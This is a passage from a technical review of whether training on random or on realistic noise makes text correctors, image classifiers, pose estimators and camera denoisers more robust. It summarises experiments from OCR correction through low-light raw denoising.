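The best training noise is always above the test noise, but the gain is negligible at the lowest level and reaches two points only at the highest. In a further experiment on another image collection, matched noise generally gave the best accuracy on the training images at each level. The extra noise helped only on new images, so it seems to work by reducing overfitting. If so, the advantage should shrink as the training set grows. Under the formula for linear denoisers in the theory section, the best level also approaches the matched one with more data, although it can start below it.

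Other experiments found no advantage in training with extra noise. *Neural Network Analytic Continuation for Monte Carlo* (2023) trained networks to reconstruct spectra from noisy simulation results, and the error at each test noise level was smallest when the networks were trained at the same level. The training and test spectra came from the same artificial family, so there were no other differences between them that extra noise could have compensated for.

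Too much noise can also do clear harm. In Sperber and colleagues' speech translation experiments, the best level of training noise was far below the speech recogniser's error rate. In *Scrambled text*, Bourne (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to correct OCR errors and found that training text with too few errors worked better than text with too many. Translating and correcting both require the model to recover the damaged words, and heavy noise can make this impossible. A name recogniser only has to find the names and their classes, often with help from the surrounding words, so it may tolerate more noise.

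Slight over-noising is therefore reasonable when the measured noise is known to be incomplete or the training set is small, as long as the task remains solvable under the added noise. There isn't enough evidence to recommend it in other cases.

### How to compare two kinds of noise fairly

One fair control is to give both kinds of noise the same level, so that only the pattern of errors differs. The level can be measured in characters or in words. Because realistic errors cluster within words, equal character error rates don't mean equal numbers of damaged words. For a task that labels words, the share of damaged words is probably the better measure. The 2021 generator damaged 18 percent of words, and random noise set to only about 3.7 percent would damage the same share of five-letter words.

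Measured noise can be adjusted too. Bourne estimates a table of character errors from real OCR output and rescales it to any chosen error rate. Suppose the table keeps "e" 94 percent of the time, turns it into "c" 4 percent of the time and deletes it 2 percent of the time. For a target error rate of 20 percent, he sets the probability of keeping "e" to 80 percent and multiplies the other two probabilities by 0.20/0.06, which gives 13.3 and 6.7 percent, so "c" remains twice as likely as a deletion.

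This method gives every character the same chance of an error, even though an engine misreads some characters more often than others. Multiplying all the error probabilities by the same factor would preserve those differences. The actual error rate can also differ from the target. In Bourne's printed example, a target of 50 percent produced a rate of 62 percent, so it is safer to measure the rate in the finished text than to rely on the setting.

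The other control is to tune the level separately for each kind of noise and compare the best results. This suits a developer deciding which noise to use, who doesn't need to use both at the same level. Both kinds need the same number of levels tried, and the level needs to be chosen on real noisy examples outside the test set. Namysl and colleagues came close to this in 2020, but they tried several levels of random noise and only one measured matrix, so picking the best random-noise result on the test set would slightly favour random noise.

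## Does training on one image corruption protect against others?

Training on one image corruption usually helps with other corruptions that damage the same aspects of a picture, but often not with any others. For example, training on random pixel noise also improves performance on blurred and JPEG-compressed images, but not on foggy ones. The level of the training noise affects how many other corruptions the training helps with, which partly explains why two well-known studies reached different conclusions about whether it helps with any.

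### Two studies of pixel noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 classes, each network on one kind of distortion. The networks far outperformed human observers on the distortion they were trained on. Two of the distortions were uniform noise, which adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25 percent) on the other.

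Training on more kinds of distortion barely helped networks handle unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight image conditions at once, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks did well on all eight conditions but scored 11 to 14 percent on the noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70 percent.

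Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got the opposite result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They started with ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photos, and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 synthetic corruptions to ImageNet photos at five severities. Average accuracy on this benchmark rose from 39.2 to 49.4 percent, while accuracy on uncorrupted images fell only from 76.1 to 75.9 percent.

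Three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of pixel noise, including Gaussian noise itself. Training on Gaussian noise did protect against another of the three, impulse noise, which is the benchmark's version of salt-and-pepper noise. Accuracy on it rose from 24 to 57 percent, recovering 63 percent of the accuracy lost to the corruption. On the twelve corruptions that are not pixel noise, accuracy rose from 42.3 to 47.1 percent, recovering 14 percent of the loss.

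### What differed between the two studies?

Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study used far more severe noise. A rough calculation supports them. Geirhos and colleagues first cut the contrast of these images to 30 percent, so that every pixel lay between 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The same noise hides more of a picture when the picture itself varies less. Relative to the remaining contrast, their strongest uniform noise had a standard deviation of about 1.7, compared with 0.5 in the training of Rusak and colleagues. Even their lightest salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces 10 percent of the pixels, comes to about 0.5 on this scale. (These figures ignore the clipping of values that fall below black or above white.)

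The reduced contrast may also have let the networks use a shortcut. When all genuine pixels are grey, every black or white pixel must be noise, so a network can learn to ignore those pixels and rely on the rest. This would work very well on salt-and-pepper noise but would not help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel a little. Geirhos and colleagues did not examine what their networks had learned, so this is only a possible explanation.

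The training procedures differed too. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network and kept half of each batch clean. They got worse results when they trained from scratch on Gaussian noise, though they give no figures. A lack of clean images is less likely to explain the earlier failure, because the training data for the two networks trained on eight conditions also included undistorted photographs.

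In the theory section's linear model, only the covariance of the noise matters, so uniform and salt-and-pepper noise should be interchangeable at suitable levels. In the 2018 study, this rule failed badly for a deep network under heavy noise. At the more moderate levels used in 2020, the different kinds of pixel noise were much closer to interchangeable.

### Matching the test noise can narrow the protection

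Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on the same five levels of Gaussian noise that ImageNet-C uses (standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.38), which allows a comparison between matched noise and noise that is too strong. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

| Test corruption | No noise training | Gaussian noise at the test levels | Gaussian noise at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
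| Gaussian noise | 29 | 67 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 |
| Blur as through frosted glass | 27 | 33 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 60 | 62 |
| Snow | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Fog | 46 | 45 | 44 |
| Reduced contrast | 39 | 41 | 39 |

Training on the matched levels scores 9 points higher on Gaussian noise than training on stronger noise. Training on stronger noise does better on both kinds of blur and on pixelation, and it averages 47.1 percent on the twelve corruptions that aren't noise, against 45.2 percent for the matched levels. A developer who knows the input will contain Gaussian noise at certain levels should train on those levels. If the input may also be blurred or compressed, stronger noise is the better choice in this experiment.

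A likely reason is that strong noise hides fine detail, so the network has to recognise objects from their coarser features. Blur, pixelation and compression also destroy fine detail but leave the coarser features intact. Fog and reduced contrast shrink the differences in brightness that those coarser features depend on, so there is no reason to expect noise training to help in those cases.

Training on one kind of corruption can even make a network less accurate on others. In adversarial training, developers train a network on images with small pixel changes calculated to fool it. Rusak and colleagues found that a large network trained this way had 4.6 percent accuracy on foggy images, compared with 49.1 percent for an ordinary network of the same size. On images with reduced contrast, the adversarially trained network had 9.3 percent accuracy and the ordinary one had 42.8 percent.

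Combining different kinds of training image can improve accuracy on corruptions that one kind alone handles poorly. Rusak and colleagues added stylised photographs to noise training, using an algorithm that replaces a photograph's surface texture with that of a painting. Accuracy on fog was 44 percent with noise alone, 47 percent for a published network trained on stylised images alone, and 57 percent with the combination. However, adding the stylised images lowered accuracy on out-of-focus blur from 47 to 41 percent.

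### Measuring how alike two corruptions are

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun (2021) asked whether it is possible to predict which augmentations will help with which corruptions. The method represents each augmentation or corruption as a point in a feature space, where those with similar visual effects lie close together. The Minimal Sample Distance is the distance from a test corruption to the nearest sampled training augmentation.

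Using the minimum distance instead of the average matters when the training images vary a lot. Suppose three sampled augmentations lie at distances of 1, 6 and 9 from a blur. The average distance is 5.3, which suggests the augmentation is poor preparation for the blur, but the minimum is 1 because one of the three samples is almost the same as the blur. The measure is therefore similar to coverage, but it also counts near misses and doesn't depend on how often they occur.

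Mintun found that accuracy on a corruption correlates strongly with how perceptually similar the augmented training images are to it. Mintun then assembled a new set of corruptions perceptually dissimilar from those in ImageNet-C, and recent augmentation methods gave significantly less protection against the new set. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C apparently came from training images that happened to resemble its corruptions.

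Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested many training methods on both the standard corruptions and Mintun's dissimilar ones. One comparison tests the effect of random noise. They trained one network with random erasing, which blanks out parts of the image, and another with random erasing plus random noise in patches. The training noise included none of the types that occur in the tests. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the added training noise, on three collections of small images.

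| Image collection | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.9 → 85.0 | 78.4 → 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.8 → 62.4 | 52.3 → 55.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 26.4 → 27.5 | 32.1 → 33.3 |

On CIFAR-100, training with random noise recovered 43 percent of the accuracy lost to standard corruptions and 13 percent of the accuracy lost to dissimilar ones. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. On TinyImageNet, accuracy rose by about one point on each set of corruptions, which may be chance, since Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs. Random noise helped a little with corruptions chosen to be unlike the usual ones, but a benchmark full of noise and blur would greatly overstate this benefit.

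Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured similarity by training networks instead of comparing images. Their overlap score for corruptions A and B asks how much of the benefit of matched training one gets by training on the other corruption:

overlap = ½ · (gain on B from training on A / gain on B from training on B + gain on A from training on B / gain on A from training on A)

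A gain is the increase in the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps on corrupted images. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 40 percent of its clean accuracy on blurred images, a network trained on noise keeps 50 percent, and a network trained on blur keeps 80 percent. Training on noise then gains 10 points and training on blur gains 40, a ratio of 0.25. If training on blur gains 5 points on noisy images and training on noise gains 50, the second ratio is 0.10. The overlap between noise and blur is the average of the two ratios, 0.175. Negative results count as zero.

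Laugros and colleagues calculated this score for all pairs of 40 synthetic corruptions and sorted the corruptions into six families. Five have an obvious visual meaning: spatial changes such as rotation, blurs, changes in lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is mixed. They then tested 21 existing networks on all 40 corruptions. The networks' accuracy losses on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions were in the same family and 0.10 when they were in different families. A network's resistance to one kind of blur is therefore a good guide to its resistance to other blurs, but a very poor guide to its resistance to colour changes.

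This suggests that developers could find out which families of corruption occur in real input and train on at least one or two members of each, which would be easier than measuring the exact distribution of errors. However, the families come from tests of one small network trained on a tenth of the ImageNet classes, so they might be different for another model.

### Natural dataset shifts are not input noise

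*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. It found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as noise and simulated weather, often gave little or no robustness to natural differences between image datasets. Most of the robustness techniques it examined gave no protection against these natural differences. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which helped in several cases but was far from eliminating the loss in performance.

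This result is weaker evidence against random noise than it sounds, because the natural shifts in such tests are mostly of another kind. Laugros and colleagues describe several commonly used collections. ImageNet-V2 was collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure for gathering photographs, ObjectNet shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings. None of these collections was made by corrupting clean images.

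Noise training prepares a model for the noising process P(x̃ | x), whereas a new image collection changes the distribution of the clean inputs x. Even training on perfectly measured camera noise would not prepare a model for drawings. The 2020 comparison is therefore good evidence that noise training doesn't make models robust in general, but weak evidence about whether random noise can replace real sensor noise in training.

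Laugros and colleagues found a closer relation between synthetic and natural tests. They built many sets of six synthetic corruptions and compared how much accuracy networks lost on each set and on natural image collections. For ObjectNet, the average correlation between the two losses was 0.695 when the six corruptions came from only two families and 0.757 when each came from a different family. Using six families instead of two raised the correlation for all five natural collections they tried.

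These correlations don't contradict the 2020 result. Some of the 21 networks were trained on very large collections of extra images, which can improve performance on both synthetic and natural tests. This could produce a correlation between the two even if adding synthetic corruptions to the training images did nothing for natural shifts.

### Real fog, snow and darkness

Bad weather and poor light are closer to input noise, because one can imagine the same street on a clear day. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models were trained on a collection of street scenes called Cityscapes. The paper compared their accuracy under the usual synthetic corruptions, at the middle severity, with their accuracy on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken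 in adverse conditions. It reports a very strong positive correlation between average accuracy under the synthetic corruptions and accuracy on the real photographs, and an even stronger one when only the worst synthetic corruption is used. It concludes that there is no need to collect such photographs.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same comparison in nearly the same words, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. It also compares specific synthetic corruptions with the real conditions they imitate, such as snow, fog and changes in lighting, and again finds positive correlations.

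The evidence supports using synthetic corruptions to choose between existing models. It does not show that training on them helps in real fog, because the comparison does not vary the training noise. A generally better model tends to label clean, synthetic and real images more accurately, which is enough to produce a strong correlation.

Training on the test corruptions could also destroy the correlation between synthetic and real scores. Suppose model A scores 50 on synthetic corruptions and 40 on real ones, while model B scores 60 and 50. The synthetic test correctly ranks B first. If A's developers train it on the synthetic corruptions, its scores might become 65 and 42. The test would then rank A first, although B is still better on real photographs. Mintun's dissimilar corruptions revealed a similar weakness in ImageNet-C. A synthetic test is most trustworthy when none of the models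 trained on corruptions that closely resemble those in the test.

Together with the 2020 comparison, this suggests that the type of real change matters a lot. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier evidence that robustness to synthetic blur predicts robustness to real blur very well. Synthetic corruptions seem to represent real damage to an image reasonably well, but they poorly represent a change in what the images show.

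### Training images that look less real

Siedel and colleagues found a case where making training images less realistic improved the model, which is evidence that realism isn't what matters. They trained networks on photographs mixed with images from a generative model, and repainted some of the generated images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings.

They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and variation of the features that another network extracts from two sets of images. A low value means the sets are alike. On CIFAR-100, the generated images had an FID of 3.3 before repainting. When generated images made up 70 percent of the training mixture, accuracy on clean images peaked with 40 percent of the generated images repainted (FID 9.6), and accuracy on corrupted images peaked with 50 percent repainted (FID 13.1).

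Adding generated images to the photographs raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 48.8 to 52.0 percent, and repainting raised it to 63.7 percent. With repainting, accuracy on uncorrupted images also rose, from 80.3 to 81.3 percent. When the team added TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen alteration to each image, accuracy on corrupted images reached 71.6 percent.

Siedel and colleagues think repainting works because it replaces the flawed textures of generated images, so the network learns from their shapes. None of the test corruptions looks like a painting, but they also make texture unreliable. Similarly, training on scrambled words taught Belinkov and Bisk's translation model to ignore letter order. In both cases the training data were less realistic than the test data, but they stopped the model from relying on something that the test errors would damage.

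The benefit was smaller on Mintun's dissimilar corruptions. On CIFAR-100, the full method beat TrivialAugment alone by 6.2 points on the standard corruptions and by 3.0 on the dissimilar ones. All these tests use synthetic corruptions, so how much of the gain would remain on photographs damaged in use is still unknown. Repainting makes training two to three times slower.

Training on generated images without such treatment can make a model fragile. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs fell from 80.1 percent accuracy on clean images to 56.3 percent under shot noise, the grain of a picture taken in low light. Its counterpart trained on generated images fell from 42.9 to 5.1 percent.

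That counterpart was a weak model, but its weakness does not explain the whole difference. SynCLR, a stronger model trained on generated images, scored 80.5 percent on clean images, compared with 76.7 percent for MoCo v3, which was trained on photographs. Under shot noise, SynCLR scored 43.2 percent and MoCo v3 scored 57.1 percent. The paper attributes this to real photographs already containing some noise, blur and bad weather, which generated images currently lack. If so, ordinary training on photographs includes a small amount of real error, and adding random noise helps less than it would with perfectly clean images. A developer who switches to generated images may need added noise more.

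### The same amount of noise in a different pattern

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) separated the pattern of the noise from its amount. They used a small network that recognises clothing in greyscale images, and added the noise to the activations of an inner layer (the numbers it outputs) instead of to the images.

The researchers ran clean and altered copies of the training images through the network and recorded how each alteration changed the activations at one layer. From these differences they calculated a covariance matrix, which describes how strongly each activation varies and which ones vary together. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean images, adding Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer's activations. For comparison, they also used noise that kept each activation's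 variance but not the correlations, and noise with the same variance for every activation. They scaled all three types of noise to the same average variance, so only the pattern differed.

On images with strong motion blur, the network scored 30 percent without noise training, 29 percent with either of the simpler kinds of noise, and 64 percent with the full covariance. Knowing how much each activation varied therefore did not help without knowing which ones varied together. Similarly, in the linear example with ten features, evenly spread noise did little against errors concentrated in one place.

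For most natural image corruptions, training with noise whose covariance was measured from a different corruption gave little or no benefit over training without noise. Unstructured noise gave some protection against Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow, which scatter small changes across the image. No type of noise helped against elastic distortion.

The results were different for deliberate attacks. When Preble and colleagues measured the covariance on one kind of attack, the noise also protected against other kinds. A covariance measured from images with plain Gaussian noise worked about as well, and at one high attack strength it beat the covariance measured from the attack itself, 33 percent to 25 percent.

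Each of these figures averages ten runs, and the team reports similar results for a transformer on colour images. However, the networks and images are small, and the alterations are synthetic. The experiment is the clearest evidence in this section for training on measured noise, but a developer who trains a network on measured motion blur may gain almost nothing if the images it later receives are altered in a different way.

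### Two kinds of real light on a model spacecraft

*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) uses real images from the SPEED+ benchmark. The task is to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from a single image. Almost no labelled photographs from orbit exist, so the training images are computer-rendered. The test images are photographs of a physical model under two kinds of lighting. A lightbox gives diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and a sunlamp gives a harsh, directed beam.

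To prepare the model for harsh light, Dolgov altered the training images with random changes in brightness and contrast, soft patches of glare, blur, Gaussian noise and erased patches. He compared training with and without these alterations in two set-ups. In one, he froze the pretrained image network and trained only a small part on top of it. In the other, he also trained the last stage of the image network. The table gives the average orientation error, converted to degrees. Random guessing would give an error of about 126 degrees.

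| Set-up | Altered training images | Rendered images | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network frozen | No | 59 | 101 | 114 |
| Network frozen | Yes | 68 | 98 | 107 |
| Last stage trained | No | 18 | 67 | 88 |
| Last stage trained | Yes | 18 | 57 | 84 |

When the last stage of the network was trained, the alterations lowered the error on lightbox images by about 10 degrees in each of three runs. On sunlamp images, the error rose by 7 degrees in one run and fell by 3 and 15 in the others, so the average gain of 4 degrees could easily be chance. When the whole network was frozen, the alterations helped more on sunlamp images than on lightbox images, but they raised the error on rendered images by 9 degrees.

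So the same training noise helped more with one real condition or the other, depending on which part of the model could learn from it. No measure of image similarity alone could have predicted this reversal, because both set-ups used the same images.

Dolgov explains the lightbox gain by arguing that smooth changes in brightness imitate diffuse light, whereas a direct beam produces sharp highlights, hard shadows and saturated pixels. His image statistics only partly support this. The altered images did not closely resemble either set of photographs. Their brightness distribution was somewhat closer to that of the lightbox photographs than to that of the sunlamp photographs, but the same was true of the unaltered images. The alterations moved the training images further from both sets in the sharpness of edges and fine detail.

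Removing blur and noise from the training alterations made lightbox results worse in all three runs. Sunlamp results changed by no more than about 10 degrees in either direction, which doesn't settle whether realistic noise helps there, because repeating one of the original runs on different hardware moved its sunlamp error by 8 degrees. Alterations that imitate highlights and hard shadows would be a better test, and Dolgov suggests them as future work.

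Training the last stage reduced the error more than any alteration of the images did. It cut the error by 34 degrees on the lightbox photographs and 26 on the sunlamp ones, without any attempt to imitate either kind of lighting. The resulting model was still badly overconfident. Dolgov set a margin of error around each estimated orientation, wide enough to contain the true orientation for 90 percent of rendered images. The margin contained it for only 21–27 percent of the lightbox photographs, and altering the images raised this to 33–38 percent. For the sunlamp photographs, the alterations raised it from 9–13 percent to 13–15 percent.

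## Do systems that remove noise need a more exact noise model?

The image models in the previous section only had to recognise an object or estimate a position despite the damage. A denoiser or text corrector has to undo the damage, so training it with an accurate model of how the damage arose plausibly matters more. It does matter for very dark photographs, where training on a realistic noise model instead of a simple one cut the remaining squared error to about a third. In ordinary light the simple model works just as well, and a denoiser that estimates the noise from the photograph itself may not need realistic training noise.

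### Why correcting is more sensitive than classifying

For a corrupted input x̃, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each clean input x that could lie behind it:

P(x | x̃) = P(x̃ | x) · P(x) / P(x̃)

Here P(x) is how common the clean input is, and P(x̃ | x) is the noising process. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the most probable correction is the one with the largest P(x̃ | x) · P(x). A corrector that has learned the wrong noising process uses the wrong P(x̃ | x) in this product.

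A classifier only needs a label y. If the label depends on nothing but the clean input, its probability is a sum over all clean inputs:

P(y | x̃) = Σ P(y | x) · P(x | x̃)

The noising process still matters here, but the sum is over all clean inputs with the same label, so a wrong noise model does no harm if it only moves probability among those inputs.

Suppose a farm journal contains the sentence "The vet examined the eow", where only "cow" and "sow" fit and "cow" is three times as common. A recognition engine may misread "c" as "e" because the letters look similar, whereas a typist is more likely to hit "e" instead of "s" because the keys are next to each other.

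| Source of errors | "cow" becomes "eow" | "sow" becomes "eow" | Probability of "cow" | Best correction | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition engine | 4% | 0.2% | 98% | cow | livestock |
| Random edits | 0.04% | 0.04% | 75% | cow | livestock |
| Typist | 0.05% | 1% | 13% | sow | livestock |

A corrector trained on random edits would output "cow" when given typed text and be wrong 87 percent of the time, while a topic classifier gets the right answer in every row.

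For any ideal system, changing the noise model moves at most as much probability between labels as it moves between clean inputs. Switching from the engine's noise model to the typist's moves 85 percentage points of probability from "cow" to "sow" but none between topics. But a classifier that has to separate reports on cattle from reports on pigs is no better off than the corrector, because "cow" and "sow" now lead to different labels. A system can tolerate a less exact noise model when the plausible originals share an answer, but a corrector has a different answer for each original.

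The rule applies to ideal systems, so trained networks may not follow it. But the handwriting and Uzbek correctors in earlier sections are consistent with it, since both did worse when trained with random noise than with more realistic errors.

### Gaussian denoisers on real photographs

Researchers long tested denoisers by adding Gaussian noise to clean pictures. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, used real noise instead. They photographed 50 scenes with four cameras, taking each scene once at low sensitivity, to get an almost noise-free picture, and once at high sensitivity with a shorter exposure. They then corrected the clean picture for small shifts and lighting changes between the two shots.

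They scored each method by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). A rise of 3 dB means the average squared error has halved. BM3D, a method from 2007, uses hand-designed rules to find similar patches in a picture and filter them together. MLP and TNRD are networks trained on Gaussian noise, and both had matched or beaten BM3D in earlier tests on synthetic noise.

| Method | Applied directly | Applied after evening out the noise |
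|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 46.63 | 47.14 |
| MLP | 42.70 | 45.70 |
| TNRD | 44.98 | 45.69 |

The noisy photographs themselves score 39.39, so Gaussian training was still useful. Even MLP halved the squared error. But both networks did clearly worse than the older method, and Plötz and Roth conclude that the networks generalise poorly to noise they were not trained on.

MLP's training noise had the wrong strength as well as the wrong type. The noise in the photographs had an average standard deviation of about 2.74 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, while the weakest noise in MLP's training had a standard deviation of 10. The linear denoiser from the theory section shows what this can do. Take a wall whose texture has a standard deviation of 5. The denoiser multiplies every deviation from the average brightness by

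texture variance / (texture variance + noise variance)

With the correct noise variance of 7.5, the factor is 0.77 and the squared error falls from 7.5 to 5.8. If the denoiser instead assumes a noise variance of 100, the factor is 0.2, which removes four fifths of the texture and raises the error to 16.3. A classifier that only decides whether a spot is brighter or darker than average gets the same answer with either factor.

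Noise strength is a less likely explanation for TNRD's loss, because Plötz and Roth trained it at ten levels that covered the range in the photographs. But the training noise was still the wrong type. Noise in a camera sensor grows with brightness, whereas the Gaussian training noise has the same strength everywhere. The right-hand column shows the results after a transformation that makes the sensor noise more even. The transformation improved MLP by 3.0 dB and TNRD by 0.7 dB, but TNRD still had about 40 percent more squared error than BM3D.

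Hand-designed methods can also depend on the type of noise. NCSR, which uses no noisy training examples, gained 4.2 dB from the same transformation. Such methods usually assume Gaussian noise in their formulas, so they still need a noise model even without training.

*RENOIR* (2014) had also found BM3D ahead of five other methods on photographs from three cameras, although Plötz and Roth criticise the alignment of that collection's image pairs. But *Chaining Identity Mapping Modules for Image Denoising* (2017) reports that a network trained only on synthetic noise beat BM3D on Plötz and Roth's own collection, the Darmstadt photographs. BM3D's earlier lead is therefore better evidence about particular networks than about Gaussian training in general.

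### Realistic camera noise in the dark

Realism matters most in extreme darkness, where software has to brighten a picture 100 to 300 times and so amplifies every fault of the electronics. The noise model in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) simulates the random arrival of light particles, electronic noise with occasional extreme values, faint stripes along the rows of pixels and the rounding of brightness values. The usual simple model, Poisson–Gaussian noise, includes only the random arrival of light and Gaussian noise from the electronics.

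*Lighting Every Darkness in Two Pairs* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) compared both models on photographs from a Sony camera, using the same type of network throughout. The scores are in decibels, and the columns show how much the pictures had to be brightened.

| Training data | ×100 | ×250 | ×300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson–Gaussian noise, measured on the camera | 39.2 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
| Physics-based noise, measured on the camera | 41.8 | 38.8 | 35.9 |
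| About 1,800 real pairs | 41.7 | 39.1 | 37.4 |
| Virtual cameras, then six real pairs | 42.0 | 39.3 | 36.7 |

At the two higher settings, the physics-based model gains about 5 dB over the simple one. Both models are based on measured noise, so the difference comes from which noise sources each model includes.

The physics-based model's advantage disappears in better light. On another set of pictures from a Sony camera, Jin and colleagues report 37.7 dB for the simple model and 42.5 dB for the physics-based one when the pictures are brightened ×200. At ×10 both reach 50.0 dB, and without extra brightening the simple model leads by 54.4 dB to 52.8 dB. This fits Bayes' rule, because when noise is weak, few originals could plausibly have produced the picture, so a wrong noise model does little harm.

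Modeling the right noise sources seems to matter more than measuring their exact strengths. For a Fuji camera, the 2021 work used noise parameters from three other cameras instead of measuring the Fuji. The resulting denoiser came within 0.3 dB of one trained on real pairs from the Fuji. It beat one trained on Gaussian and Poisson noise by 1.0 dB at ×100 and by 4.4 dB at ×300.

*YOND* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by training denoisers with the measured noise parameters of the wrong camera. Averaged over eight test conditions, denoising quality fell by 0.2 dB with the simple noise model and 0.6 dB with the physics-based one. The wrong parameters did better in a few conditions, and Feng and colleagues suspect this happened because the calibrated values did not match the noise in the actual pictures. They left out the darkest pictures, where errors in the parameters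 could do more harm.

More measurement does not always make generated noise better. *Noise Modeling in One Hour* (Li, Jiang and Iso, 2025) drops two of the usual calibration steps and reports an improvement of up to 0.54 dB over the best previous method of generating noise.

Real pairs also have weaknesses. In *Learnability Enhancement for Low-light Raw Denoising* (2022), a denoiser trained on them scored 42.0 dB on one collection at ×200, while one trained with the physics-based model scored 43.4. A method that combined real pairs with noise modelling did best, at 44.5. Feng and colleagues point out that public collections of pairs often contain leftover noise in the clean picture or a slight misalignment, and that networks overfit to the cameras in them. A denoiser learns to reproduce its training target, so such faults may hurt it more than they would hurt a classifier.

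### Virtual cameras and six real pairs

The method in the last row of the table above needs no calibration of the target camera. Jin and colleagues describe a camera's noise with ten parameters of the physics-based model. They divide the plausible range of each parameter into equal steps and build a series of virtual cameras, which correspond to no real product. At every training step, they pick one virtual camera at random and add its noise to clean photographs. The network has a small set of weights for each virtual camera and a much larger set that all of them share.

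To adapt the network to a real camera, they average the camera-specific weights, freeze the shared ones and train briefly on six real pairs, two for each level of brightening. They then add a small branch that learns the noise their noise model leaves out. The adaptation takes 1,500 training steps, compared with 257,600 for the training before it.

Jin and colleagues' method, which uses virtual cameras and six real image pairs, beat the calibrated physics-based model by 0.2 to 0.7 dB, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 dB when both used a better training recipe. In the darkest pictures, training with 1,800 real pairs was still 0.7 dB better than training with six. Jin and colleagues state that the parameter ranges for their virtual cameras include the cameras in the test, so a sensor outside those ranges might need more than six pairs.

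Variety among the real pairs mattered more than their number. A camera's noise changes with its gain (how strongly it amplifies the signal), and the logarithm of the noise level is roughly a straight-line function of the logarithm of the gain. Two pairs are enough to estimate that line, but only if their gains are far enough apart. In a test on synthetic noise at ×100, two pairs with different gains gave 43.8 dB, compared with 41.3 for one pair, 41.7 for two pairs with similar gains and 41.4 for four such pairs.

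The noise used in earlier training still matters after a network is adapted on a few real pairs. Jin and colleagues trained another network, AINDNet, on either Gaussian or physics-based noise, then adapted both versions on about 300 real pairs. In the darkest pictures (×300), the physics-based version scored 34.6 dB and the Gaussian version 32.2 dB, so the real pairs did not make up for a poor noise model. In the less dark pictures (×100), the Gaussian version did better, scoring 40.6 dB against 39.8 dB.

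Later work has mostly changed where the virtual cameras come from. *Adaptive Domain Learning for Cross-domain Image Denoising* (2024) argues that the method of Jin and colleagues depends heavily on what it learns from simulated cameras. Its own method did better when pictures from other real sensors replaced the simulated data. *From Synthetic to Real* (2024) instead trains on a far larger and more varied set of simulated noise before adapting on a few pairs. It won a challenge for this kind of denoising, although a ranking can't show how much the extra variety contributed. *TS-Diff* (2025) calibrates several real cameras and draws its virtual cameras from the range they span.

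A good score on single pictures may not be enough for every use. *Dark3R* (2026), which reconstructs 3D scenes from dark photographs, shows pictures denoised with LED in which the same feature looks different from one viewpoint to the next. This makes it harder to match points between views. This is a visual example without a measured error rate, but it illustrates a risk of reconstruction. A denoiser has to produce one version of the missing detail, and later software may treat that detail as real.

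### Estimating the noise from the photograph itself

Feng and colleagues trained their denoiser, YOND, only on Gaussian noise, yet it works on cameras it has never encountered. It gets the information about the noise from each new photograph. In their model, the variance of the noise at a pixel is

variance = α · brightness + σ²

where α depends on the camera's gain and σ² is the variance of the electronic noise. YOND looks for flat areas of the picture, where nearly all variation is noise, and fits this line to their brightness and variance. If areas with a brightness of 100 and 300 have variances of 60 and 160, then α is 0.5 and σ² is 10.

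YOND then transforms the brightness values so that the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 everywhere, removes the noise with the Gaussian denoiser and reverses the transformation. It repeats the procedure once with a better estimate of the noise, which it gets by subtracting the variation in the first denoised picture from the variation in the noisy one.

On real photographs, YOND scored higher than both calibrated noise models in all eight conditions, by 0.2 to 4.2 dB. Part of the lead came from a better network. With the same type of network as the calibrated models, YOND scored higher in five conditions and at most 0.3 dB lower in the other three.

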